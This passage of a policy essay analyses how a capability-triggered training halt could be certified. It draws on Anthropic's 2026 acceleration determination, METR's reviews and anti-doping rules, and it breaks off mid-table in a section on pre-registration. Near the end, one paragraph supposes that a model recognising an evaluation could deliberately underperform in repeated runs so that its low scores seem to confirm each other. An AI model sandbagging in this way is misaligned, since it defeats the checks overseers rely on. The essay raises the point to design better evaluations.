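On a strict reading, the definition compares one year's progress with two years' progress at the baseline pace, so a certifier needs a year to observe a doubling. If the pace doubled three months ago, progress over the past twelve months is only 1.25 times the baseline. A certifier who acts on an expected doubling can act sooner, but has to decide how far ahead to look and how confident to be.

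### The August risk report

Anthropic had already struggled to show how much AI was automating its research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February analysis and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and, when summarising the results, had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it, which is what the doubling test is meant to detect.

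The next risk report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators, which should move before finished models' scores do, pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

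The private version was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. Yet Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was accurate, since both versions put the best estimate below two, but it gave readers a poor idea of how close the estimate was to two.

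### METR's two reports

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that they held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. On 5 November METR published one report on the August risk report and another on the pace of research in October.

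In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner and Brinsa both report that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

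METR and Anthropic disagreed about less than those remarks might suggest. Zinner notes that most of the researchers concerned, at both organizations, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. They disagreed mainly about what to tell the public when the estimate is 1.5% short of the threshold. No existing measure of research progress is nearly that precise, so a ruling on the July models would have depended on who had the burden of proof.

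METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking its other evidence into account, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The earlier figure of 1.97 came from different indicators, so the 1.9 doesn't mean that progress had slowed since July.

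As with Sol's time horizon, the decision rule would determine the answer, since the point estimate is below two and the interval includes it. If the uncertainty above 1.9 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is two or more. That calculation includes only the statistical error. Choosing different models or a different method can move the estimate further than the gap between 1.9 and 2:

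| Models and method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including recent internal ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's models, before METR added the recent internal ones | about 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's models, treating one large training run as a one-off jump | about 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The 1.7 estimate comes from an earlier Anthropic system card. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi credits the internal models with the rise to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower result with all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

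The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the one-off jump. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains Ord's point that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a jump in ability that doesn't repeat. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. He may well be right, but outsiders can't weigh the redacted evidence against Ord's argument. Rodriguez also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the comparison with other developers. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

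METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny. That would count as a "substantial part" on almost any reading, but it also affects the baseline for measuring a doubling. If AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic without AI would now be progressing at about 1.18 times its old pace, and its actual pace is only about 1.6 times that. If Anthropic has to double both its past pace and the pace it would now have without AI, it is further from the threshold than it would appear from the 1.9 figure alone.

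METR acknowledges that its estimate may be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. The estimate may instead be too low if METR has given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently increased again.

thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as part of this team. She read the assessment alongside the policy and thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She was judging the situation in the autumn, so her view is compatible with how her colleagues leaned about July.

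### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports. In return, METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. For the assessment of research acceleration, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

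The hidden material included most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, according to Rodriguez, and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi. That analysis is relevant to the policy's requirement that continued progress look likely to accelerate further, because a shortage of chips, data or ideas might prevent further acceleration. METR's public conclusion, which outsiders couldn't check, was that it had seen no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detail.

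They also couldn't see METR's information on Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which Zinner found listed among the material affected by the redactions. These forecasts mattered five days later, when Anthropic based its determination on what it expected.

Access to the evidence might not have ended the dispute. METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions more serious, because another competent reader might have reached a different conclusion. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for questions this important.

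Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks METR worries about. He also said that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions, and that many of them matched his own. thezvi wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version.

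McCandlish's argument is strong for information about which research methods work. It's weaker for a forecast alone, such as "we expect a factor of 2.3 by March", because a rival would learn little from it about how to reach that figure. Publishing a forecast might still reveal something about the next model, but outsiders could later compare it with the result.

Anthropic doesn't always use its power to redact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), written for METR, states that the company could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The assessment of research acceleration used far more of the company's data, so it contained much more that Anthropic wanted to protect.

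### "May imminently meet"

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus describing its business and risks. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. In the first, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

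Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In the system card, it said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model didn't seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on the performance of current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

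Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, although they look contradictory. The card is about one model, while the filing is about the pace of improvement across models, including ones that don't exist yet.

Anthropic had a good reason not to wait. It explained in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", so by the time test scores show a faster trend, the research that produced them is already finished. Anthropic also admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration, which supports this. A company that wanted to avoid its own threshold could easily have kept citing the 1.9 figure, or the finding on Mythos 5.2, and asked for another six months of data.

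The disadvantage is that nobody outside Anthropic can test the determination. Zinner notes that the company did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. If it had published a dated forecast, an outsider could eventually show that it had been wrong. The determination is closer to the certifier's finding that a model is "too capable", which no record can disprove.

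Anthropic made the announcement in the same filing that set a price range for its shares. The top of that range would value the company at about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). An investor might be pleased that research is moving twice as fast, or alarmed that the company thinks it has reached a safety threshold. Companies can also be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so they have a reason to disclose such a finding promptly. The timing is therefore poor evidence of any particular motive.

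The choice of document is easier to criticise. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who follow the company's safety policy had to find the determination in the risk factors of a share offering. On 5 November McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on how fast Anthropic was progressing and where it stood under the policy, so the company published its determination before that report.

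### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not stop any training. The policy sets out what Anthropic plans to have in place at that point, and Zinner lists the main measures:

- an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic records critical AI development activity and uses AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- ambitious research on security
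- systematic assessments of whether models have harmful aims, by studying their internal workings and testing them under attack
- internal tests that find more ways around the company's safeguards than all the participants in its established reward schemes for outside hackers put together
- risk reports on its progress, subject to external review.

In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Rodriguez wants the company to carry out the measures it had planned and notes that it had not announced what it would do.

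Critics had already objected to the lack of a stronger consequence. In October Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, listed the dropped pause pledge among actions he thought conflicted with Anthropic's stated concern for safety. According to thezvi, Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility and listed costly decisions it had made for safety, including a delay of several months in making Mythos-class models generally available. His examples are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but Calvin's complaint was about what it had promised to do next time. Without a firm promise, outsiders may be unable to predict whether Anthropic will stop, even if it acts well in each case.

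Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay development might have applied, since both concern models past this threshold. But Anthropic named no model in its determination, and the promise to delay while it leads also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. When the company slowed some of its work at the end of November, Amodei said no safety or security risk had prompted the delay in training.

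### When a halt would have started

Suppose a self-executing halt had used Anthropic's definition as its trigger, and a certifier had access to the private figures. The date of the halt would have depended on how the certifier read the definition:

| Training stops when | Date of the halt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot rule out a doubling | By 14 August |
| Anthropic expects a doubling | 10 November, or 2 November if "may imminently meet" is enough |
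| The best estimate of the observed pace reaches 2 | None by 10 November, if the estimates are 1.97 and 1.9 |
| A released model is found to meet the threshold | None by 10 November |

METR's overall judgment of "around twice" complicates the third reading, because whether the company had to stop would depend on how the certifier interpreted "around". A certifier could treat the judgment as reaching two and order the halt on 5 November.

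The first two readings give dates up to 88 days apart. Citing METR's findings, The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training an internal model, Model 3, in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. A halt on 14 August would probably have interrupted Model 3's training and prevented Model 4's, but by 10 November both models were complete.

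## Laboratory judgment in anti-doping rules

In elite sport, separate bodies do the defining, testing and certifying that Anthropic did itself. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) lists banned substances and sets testing standards, accredited laboratories analyse samples, and independent panels hear disputes. Anti-doping is also closer to a capability halt than budget law or credit swaps are, because a laboratory test triggers the consequences. But scientists and officials still make judgments at several points, and some of those judgments have decided cases.

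### Strict liability

WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps the central rule of earlier versions, that an athlete commits a violation if a laboratory finds a banned substance in their sample. For most substances, any amount is enough. Nobody has to prove that the athlete took the substance on purpose, knew about it or was careless, a standard lawyers call strict liability.

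The rule makes cases much easier to prove, since a urine sample can look the same whether an athlete took a steroid deliberately or swallowed it in a contaminated supplement. It also means some athletes break the rule without doing anything wrong. Under the Code, a panel considers this later, when it sets the punishment. For steroids and other more serious substances, the standard ban is four years. It falls to two if the athlete can show how the substance got into their body and that they didn't take it intentionally, and the panel can remove it altogether if they were not at fault. But an athlete in an individual sport who tests positive at a competition loses their result there, whatever the explanation.

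The specimen rule applies much the same standard to developers. Training stops on any model that reaches 16 hours, even if its developer took every care and never expected that result. This is easier to justify than strict liability for athletes, because a halt is a precaution and involves no accusation of cheating.

The specimen rule, though, lets training continue when a model has no score, and it has no equivalent of the Code's provisions on missed tests. Under the Code, an athlete who refuses to give a sample without a compelling reason commits a violation. An athlete in the pool for unannounced testing also commits a violation if they have a total of three missed tests or failures to report their whereabouts in twelve months.

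### From the bottle to the hearing

The organisation that orders a test, such as a national anti-doping agency or a sport's international federation, normally runs the case that follows. It shares the decisions with several other people:

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | An officer takes a sample and seals it in two containers, A and B | The organisation chooses whom to test and when |
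| A analysis | A laboratory tests the A sample | The organisation picks a laboratory that WADA has accredited or approved |
| Report | The laboratory reports a negative, adverse or atypical result | The laboratory's scientists, with an outside expert for some substances |
| Review | The organisation looks for a medical exemption or an apparent breach of the testing standards | The organisation |
| Suspension | The athlete stops competing while the case continues | Nobody for the more serious substances, since suspension is mandatory |
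| B analysis | A laboratory tests the B sample | The athlete can request or waive it, and the organisation can order it anyway |
| Charge | The organisation accuses the athlete of a violation | The organisation |
| Hearing | A panel rules on the violation and the punishment | The panel, or on appeal usually the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) |

An adverse finding means that the laboratory has identified a banned substance. An atypical finding means that more investigation is needed to determine whether the athlete broke the rules. The choice between them has an immediate effect, because after an adverse finding for a steroid the organisation must suspend the athlete as soon as it sends the notice, before anyone opens the B sample.

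This suspension is the closest thing in the Code to a self-executing halt. It ends if the B sample fails to confirm the A sample. The athlete can also apply to end it sooner by giving a well-founded reason to expect that a panel would find no violation or no fault. At the hearing, the organisation must prove the violation to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard WADA places above a balance of probability and below proof beyond reasonable doubt. An athlete can therefore be out of competition for weeks on evidence that later fails to support a ban.

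Laboratories identify samples by code, so the analysts don't know whose urine they are testing, whereas the evaluator of an AI model almost always knows which company made it.

### The list and the Code

The rules on what laboratories test for change more often than the Code. WADA must publish a new Prohibited List at least once a year, after asking governments and sports bodies for comments. Each sports body's rules must put the new list into effect three months after publication, without a vote. This is a dynamic reference, like a halt rule that adopts whatever test suite METR currently uses. The three-month delay, however, gives athletes time to change a medicine or apply for an exemption.

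Most revisions are small. According to UK Anti-Doping's *2025 Prohibited List*, that year's version limited athletes to 36 micrograms of the asthma drug formoterol in any 12 hours but kept the daily maximum at 54. It also stopped prohibiting donation by apheresis, in which a machine separates the blood and returns part of it to the donor.

WADA has wide discretion over its Prohibited List. It may add a substance that meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it is a health risk, or its use violates "the spirit of sport". The Code's explanation of that spirit includes community, respect, and fun and joy, so reasonable people could easily disagree about whether a drug violates it. WADA's determination is final, and athletes may not challenge it. In Dworkin's terms, WADA has both final authority and something close to strong discretion.

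Closing this question keeps hearings short. A panel can consider whether a substance was in the sample, but not whether it deserves to be on the list. A similar clause in a halt rule would keep a developer from arguing, after its model scored a 16-hour time horizon, that time horizon was the wrong measure. But a substance that doesn't belong on the list stays there until WADA removes it.

WADA can change its rules on laboratory methods even faster. Its technical documents, which set requirements for particular tests, take effect on publication unless they give a later date. The new Code, by contrast, will come into force more than a year after its adoption. WAKO Asia's *WADA Approved 2027 Code and International Standards* (2026), a notice from a kickboxing federation, reports that WADA's board approved the Code on 5 December at a conference in Busan, South Korea.

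The law firm Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* describes the revision as incremental. For example, the new text sets a three-year ban for an athlete who can show how they took a serious substance in a setting unrelated to sport but can't prove a lack of intent. It also creates a procedure for an organisation that wants to drop a case after a positive test.

### A guard band for salbutamol

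Strict liability would make little sense for a drug that athletes may take in limited doses, such as salbutamol, which many people with asthma inhale. German Sport University Cologne's *S3 Beta-2 Agonists* reproduces the rule in force since January 2026, which allows an athlete to inhale up to 1,600 micrograms in 24 hours, with no more than 600 in any 8 hours. A urine concentration above 1,000 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) counts as a sign of excessive use, but the athlete can rebut this with a controlled study showing that a permitted dose produced the result.

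No laboratory measures the concentration perfectly. If it reported every reading above 1,000, it would accuse about half of the athletes whose true concentration was exactly 1,000. WADA therefore adds a margin, called a guard band, to the threshold. The result is the decision limit, and a laboratory reports an adverse finding only above it:

decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × *u*

Here *u* is the largest measurement uncertainty that WADA permits for the substance, expressed as a standard deviation. For salbutamol it is 100 ng/mL, so the guard band is 164.5 and the sum is 1,164.5. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* explains that WADA rounds decision limits up to the second significant figure, which gives 1,200. Cycling Weekly's *WADA defends salbutamol rules after criticism over Chris Froome case* gives the same limit. (WADA's current technical document for these calculations,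 according to German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances*, is TD2022DL.)

The multiplier comes from the bell curve, on which 5% of readings lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If an athlete's true concentration is 1,000 and the laboratory's uncertainty is as large as WADA permits, a reading would exceed 1,164.5 about 5% of the time. Rounding the limit up to 1,200 reduces this to about 2.3%. But an athlete with a true concentration of 1,100, over the threshold, would not exceed that limit about 84% of the time. WADA accepts these missed cases to avoid accusing innocent people. A halt under the lower-bound rule would involve the same trade-off.

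The guard band covers only the laboratory's measurement error, so it can't show whether 1,000 was the right threshold. The cyclist Chris Froome had a salbutamol reading above the decision limit in 2017, and cycling's international federation closed his case in 2018 after WADA accepted that a permitted dose could explain the reading. Ken Fitch, a scientist who had helped establish the salbutamol rules, gave evidence for Froome. Cycling Weekly reports that Fitch admitted to a "terrible blunder" in the research behind those rules. WADA replied that twenty years of scientific literature supported the threshold. The dispute was about how people's bodies process the drug, so more precise laboratory equipment would not have settled it.

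The guard band for salbutamol raises the effective threshold by 20%, but one for time horizons would be much wider. Applying the same multiplier, on a logarithmic scale, to the uncertainty below METR's 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would raise a 16-hour threshold to a decision limit of about 32 hours, longer than any task in METR's suite.

A halt could still copy the way WADA sets its guard band, which depends on the largest uncertainty a laboratory may have, not on the uncertainty in the athlete's own test. A careless laboratory therefore doesn't give anyone a higher limit. If a halt instead requires the whole confidence interval to lie above 16 hours, a poor test benefits the developer by widening the interval. Drafters could fix the guard band in advance and refuse to count any test whose uncertainty exceeds a set maximum. They would also need a default for when no test qualifies.

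### Tests that people read by eye

Erythropoietin, or EPO, is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which helps in endurance sports. The body makes its own EPO, so a laboratory has to show that at least some of the EPO in a sample is synthetic. The laboratory uses an electric current to draw the proteins through a gel, where natural and synthetic EPO form bands in slightly different places. There is no decision limit for this test. A scientist judges the result by comparing the position and shape of the bands with those of reference samples.

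Chen, in *Exhibit A Expert Opinion of Dr. David D. Y. Chen*, calls the gel method imperfect because the bands often spread. He says analysts commonly adjust how much of the sample they put on the gel until it is about as intense as a sample known to be negative, so that they can compare the two properly. The analyst's choice therefore affects the evidence, much as the choice of harness affects a model's score.

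To guard against misreadings, a laboratory must get a second opinion from a member of WADA's EPO working group before it reports an adverse or atypical finding. The case of Peter Bol, an Australian 800-metre runner, shows that this precaution isn't always enough.

In January 2023, Bol learned that his A sample had produced an adverse finding for synthetic EPO, and Athletics Australia suspended him, as the Code required. A month later the B sample came back as atypical. The suspension ended because this result didn't confirm the first. Sport Integrity Australia's *Statement on the Peter Bol matter* confirmed both results. Bol considered himself exonerated, but the agency kept investigating. *Peter Bol and the case of the atypical test* (2023), an explainer from New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission, pointed out that an atypical finding is not a negative one.

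The agency turned to a different accredited laboratory and another EPO expert, according to ESPN. In August it announced that further analysis had produced "varying expert opinions" on whether the sample was positive, and that the A sample now counted as negative. AAP's *Peter Bol exonerated as anti-doping case is dropped* quotes the agency's decision not to pursue a violation. InDaily's *All doping charges against Peter Bol dropped* (2023) reports that WADA was satisfied with how the agency had acted.

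The agency's reasoning follows from the burden of proof. If qualified experts can't agree on what a gel shows, an organisation is unlikely to satisfy a panel that the athlete used EPO. But the experts' disagreement emerged only because Bol's B sample led people to re-examine an A sample that a laboratory and an outside expert had already called positive.

Further readings can also count against an athlete. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) case *TAS 2007/A/1444 UCI c/Iban Mayo & RFEC* describes how a Spanish cyclist's national federation twice stopped proceedings against him in 2007 because his EPO results were inconclusive. The international federation appealed, and CAS banned him for two years.

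Blood profiles depend even more on experts. Under the Athlete Biological Passport, laboratories measure an athlete's blood repeatedly over months or years. Software calculates the range to expect from that person and flags values outside it. An unusual value can come from doping, illness or training at altitude, so a panel of three experts examines the profile without knowing the athlete's name. All three must consider doping the likely explanation before the case can go ahead.

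Under the Code, the suspension begins when the organisation notifies the athlete of an adverse laboratory finding. For a blood profile, it becomes mandatory only after the experts have finished their review and the organisation has brought a charge. Findings that depend more on judgment are therefore checked more before the suspension becomes automatic. A halt could likewise require more checking for the open-ended tasks that METR's researchers score themselves than for tasks that a program can score.

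### Who has to prove a laboratory mistake

Behind every result are many small steps, such as storing the sample at the right temperature and calibrating the instruments. If an organisation had to prove all of them afresh in every case, a hearing could last for months. WADA avoids this with a legal presumption:

1. The panel presumes that an accredited or approved laboratory followed the International Standard for Laboratories, WADA's detailed rules for handling and analysing samples.
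2. The athlete can rebut this by proving, on a balance of probability, that the laboratory departed from the standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the adverse finding.
3. The organisation must then prove, to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, that the departure did not cause the finding.

The system depends on this device, which lets a panel rely on a result without repeating the laboratory's work but still lets the athlete challenge a particular mistake. It also gives laboratories a reason to get accredited. In the American cyclist Tyler Hamilton's case, *CAS 2005/A/884 Tyler Hamilton v. United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA)* (2006), the Court of Arbitration for Sport panel held that the burden of proof shifts when a laboratory isn't accredited for the particular test it used.

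The Spanish cyclist Iñigo Landaluze (also spelled Landaluce) overcame the presumption in 2006. A French laboratory had tested his urine after a stage of the 2005 Dauphiné Libéré race. *Landaluce decision, machine engrish* (2006), a machine translation of the award, gives his ratio of testosterone to a related hormone as 9.2. A ratio above 4 required investigation. The laboratory also ran a carbon isotope test, which can distinguish synthetic testosterone from the body's own. It found differences of 4.85 units in the A sample and 4.76 in the B sample, and a difference of 3 was enough to indicate doping.

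Landaluze alleged six breaches of the laboratory standard. Four concerned the science, and the experts disagreed on each. He lost all four because the presumption meant that a disagreement wasn't enough to prove a breach. He did prove that the laboratory had missed its deadlines, but every expert at the hearing agreed that the delay hadn't affected the results.

The last breach decided the case. The standard required a different analyst for the B sample, but the laboratory's director admitted that one person had handled both samples and attributed this to workload. Dawn, reporting a similar complaint by the cyclist Floyd Landis, says the rule is meant to prevent technicians from validating their own findings. Cycling's international federation now had to prove that the breach hadn't caused the positive result, but it offered little more than an assertion. A majority of the panel upheld Landaluze's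 acquittal.

The laboratories complained that the rule was too rigid and that proving a negative is almost impossible. The panel thought this argument plausible but replied that arbitrators apply rules that others write. In *CAS acquits Landaluze on technicality*, George quotes the court's statement that the ruling "does not constitute a declaration of innocence". The court also said that the laboratory's staff had acted in good faith.

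The Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu challenged the decision limits instead. A test in January 2011 found signs of synthetic growth hormone, and the International Ski Federation banned him for three years. The body also makes growth hormone, so the test compares the proportions of its different forms. The decision limits separate ordinary proportions from suspicious ones. FasterSkier, a ski-racing news site, reports that WADA aimed to be 99.99% certain that a positive result was not false. A limit that strict would wrongly flag about one in 10,000 samples from athletes who hadn't doped.

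In 2013, CAS accepted that the test itself was reliable but overturned Veerpalu's ban. According to Associated Press' *Olympic ski champion wins doping appeal at CAS*, the panel found procedural flaws in the statistics WADA had used to set the limits. It questioned the size of the samples, the exclusion of some data and the choice of statistical model. The federation had therefore not proved that the limits were as reliable as WADA intended. The panel still noted "many factors" suggesting that Veerpalu had taken growth hormone.

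A year later, CAS gave the cyclist Patrick Sinkewitz an eight-year suspension for a second violation, involving growth hormone. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Cycling doping hGH eight year suspension imposed on Patrick Sinkewitz* explains that his case was not borderline, so he couldn't benefit from the uncertainty as Veerpalu had. A faulty limit matters most for results close to it. A developer whose model scored 17 hours would have a much better case against the statistics behind a 16-hour threshold than one whose model scored 60 hours.

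Later versions of the Code made both kinds of challenge harder. When Landaluze won, any proven departure from the laboratory standard shifted the burden of proof. An athlete must now also show that the departure could reasonably have caused the result. Landaluze might still have won under the newer rule, depending on how a panel viewed the risk of one analyst handling both samples. The Code now presumes that decision limits are scientifically valid if WADA approved them after scientific consultation or if they went through peer review. An athlete who wants to dispute this must first notify WADA, which then has the right to join the case.

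These changes prevent a harmless mistake from invalidating a sound result. They also make it harder to challenge WADA's statistics, though Veerpalu's case showed that they can be flawed. An athlete paying for one case has far less money for experts than an international agency. Frontier AI companies wouldn't have that disadvantage, so a presumption in favour of the evaluator seems fairer to them than to many athletes.

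### The 23 Chinese swimmers

In early 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug, at a domestic competition. China's anti-doping agency relied on an investigation by the security ministry, which reported traces of the drug in the kitchen of the swimmers' hotel. The agency concluded that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food. It declared no violations, imposed no provisional suspensions and made nothing public.

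WADA reviewed the file and decided not to appeal. The concentrations were very low, the swimmers came from different parts of the country but had stayed in the same place, and some had tested both positive and negative within a few days. WADA said it had no evidence to disprove contamination. Journalists revealed the case in April 2024, after several of the swimmers had won Olympic medals in Tokyo.

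Critics, including the head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, objected that the rules had required suspensions and publicity. Under strict liability, an athlete who tests positive because of contaminated food has still committed a violation. The usual outcome would have been a finding of a violation without fault, which brings no ban but disqualifies the athlete's results from the competition. Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor whom WADA appointed to examine its conduct, found that the decision not to appeal was reasonable and that WADA had not favoured China. He may be right, and the swimmers may well have been blameless, but it was still a problem that an agency could drop 23 cases without telling the public.

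The cases ended without anyone having to dispute the laboratory's findings, because the national agency chose not to bring charges and WADA chose not to challenge that decision. A certifier would be using the same kind of discretion by quietly attributing a score of 20 hours to a faulty task.

The 2027 Code limits this discretion with an outside reviewer, the Independent Review Expert. It doesn't mention the swimmers, but its example is very close to their case: several athletes test positive because of a likely shared source of contamination. An organisation that is thinking of dropping such a case has to:

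- notify the athletes of the finding, and suspend them where suspension is mandatory
- ask the expert whether compelling reasons justify departing from the normal process, and send the request to WADA and everyone else with a right to appeal
- publish its reasons to those parties in a written decision, which they can take directly to CAS.

The organisation may reject the expert's advice. But if it drops the case without seeking that advice or contrary to it, and an appeal later establishes a violation, it must pay the other side's costs and may face proceedings for breaking the Code. This protects against a quiet dismissal better than a right of appeal alone, because people can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. The athletes' competitors and the public still learn nothing at this stage, and an organisation could try to conceal a case by ignoring the procedure.

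### What an AI test can borrow

A halt could adopt the presumption in favour of laboratories with few changes. If an accredited evaluator reported a score of 16 hours, training would stop unless the developer proved a departure from the testing standard that could reasonably have produced that score. A faulty task that the model had passed might qualify, but a report filed two days late would not. If the developer proved such a departure, the evaluator would have to show that the model reached 16 hours anyway, perhaps by recalculating the score without the faulty task.

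AI testing doesn't yet have a standard detailed enough to support this. AISI, METR and ARC Prize use different harnesses, limits and scoring methods, often for good reasons. Until such a standard exists, a developer can't prove that an evaluator departed from it, and a panel has no reason to presume that the evaluator followed it. Evaluators are meanwhile in the same position as the laboratory in Hamilton's case, because nobody has accredited them to run their tests.

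The presumption should also apply mainly to high scores. In sport, it helps defend positive results. The Code separately allows WADA or the organisation that ordered a test to store a negative sample and analyse it again later. A low score from an AI model may reflect only poor elicitation. If the evaluator were presumed to have got the best out of the model, outsiders would have to prove otherwise, usually without access to the model.

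The B sample is harder to reproduce in AI testing. It is collected from the athlete at the same time as the A sample and stays sealed, so a second analysis can reveal contamination or misreading in the first. A developer could deposit a sealed copy of the model's weights, and a digital fingerprint could prove that nobody had changed it. But rerunning the test produces new answers rather than rechecking the old ones, so the two scores can differ even if nobody made a mistake. If both runs use the same test suite, its faulty tasks also affect both.

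Requiring a second run to confirm the first would favour the developer, because both runs would have to trigger the halt. Suppose that a model's true success rate on 16-hour tasks is 55%, and that training stops if it succeeds in at least 10 of 20 independent attempts. One run would stop training about 75% of the time, but requiring two such runs would stop it only about 56% of the time. That reduction may be justified to protect an athlete from a wrongful ban, but it is a poor choice if missing a halt is worse than halting by mistake. Checking the original transcripts for errors would be closer to the purpose of a B sample, although it couldn't reveal ability that the model never displayed.

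A model may also react to the test. Athletes try to avoid detection too, for instance by stopping a drug before a competition, which is why the Code has unannounced tests and whereabouts rules. But a urine sample can't change in response to the laboratory once it has been collected. A model that recognises an evaluation can hold back in both runs. Its two low scores would appear to confirm each other, even though the model might be capable of more.

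## Fixing the test plan in advance

Anti-doping laboratories use methods that WADA publishes before an athlete gives a sample. AI evaluators have no such common standard, but they can still pre-register a particular test. This means recording the test plan and the decision rule, with a date, in a place where nobody can quietly change them, before collecting any results.

Fixing the test plan in advance is meant to limit the choices people make after seeing a result. Suppose a model's true time horizon is 20 hours, and the evaluator could reasonably analyse the test in four ways, each with a 30% chance of giving a score below 16 hours and missing the halt. An evaluator who picks one analysis beforehand misses the halt 30% of the time. One who tries all four and reports the lowest score misses it about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴) if the results are independent, and less often if they tend to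 agree. The evaluator can do this without lying because each analysis is defensible.

### Getting a wanted result honestly

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) demonstrated the problem with a study that appeared to show that a song makes people younger. It reported on 20 undergraduates who had listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or another tune. According to their dates of birth, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger. The difference was statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

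The data were real, but the three psychologists had left out much of what they did. They had tested 34 students, played a third song to some of them, asked roughly a dozen questions and checked the results after about every ten participants. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the difference was not significant.

They then simulated experiments in which nothing had any effect, 15,000 for each situation, and counted how often a researcher would find a significant one anyway:

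| What the researcher may do after seeing the data | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
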